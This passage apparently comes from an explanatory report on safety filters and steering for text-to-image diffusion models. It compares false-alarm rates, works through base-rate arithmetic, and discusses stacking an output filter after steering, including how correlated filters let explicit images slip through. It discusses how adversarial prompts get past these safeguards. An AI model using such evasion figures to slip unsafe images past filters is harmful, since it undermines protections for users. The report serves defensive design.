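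It makes more mistakes on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Even after the team adapted it with 200 such prompts, it stopped 5.3% of other such prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It also needs both predictions, so a model with built-in guidance would need an extra run. A four-step model would finish before the first check.

Even a false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a general service. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are unsafe, a detector that catches 95% of them with that false-alarm rate stops 95 unsafe requests and 495 harmless ones. If the service steered flagged requests instead of stopping them, most of the 495 harmless ones would still produce a usable picture. DALL·E 3's second, steered attempts worked in a similar way. Li and colleagues tested only stopping flagged requests.

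A host can add an output filter after steering. Suppose 16.7% of hostile attempts still produce unsafe images after steering, as in the MMA-Diffusion test, and the filter catches 88.1% of unsafe images, as OpenAI's did on one of its test sets. If the two fail independently, about 2% of attempts get through. Steering can also run on a model with edited weights. Na and colleagues added several steering methods to DUO, which edits weights through training, and their own method gave the best results on violence.

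Steering and filtering won't fail independently. The explicit images most likely to get past steering guided by NudeNet are those that NudeNet fails to detect, so using NudeNet again as the filter would catch few of them. A filter built on a different model should catch more.
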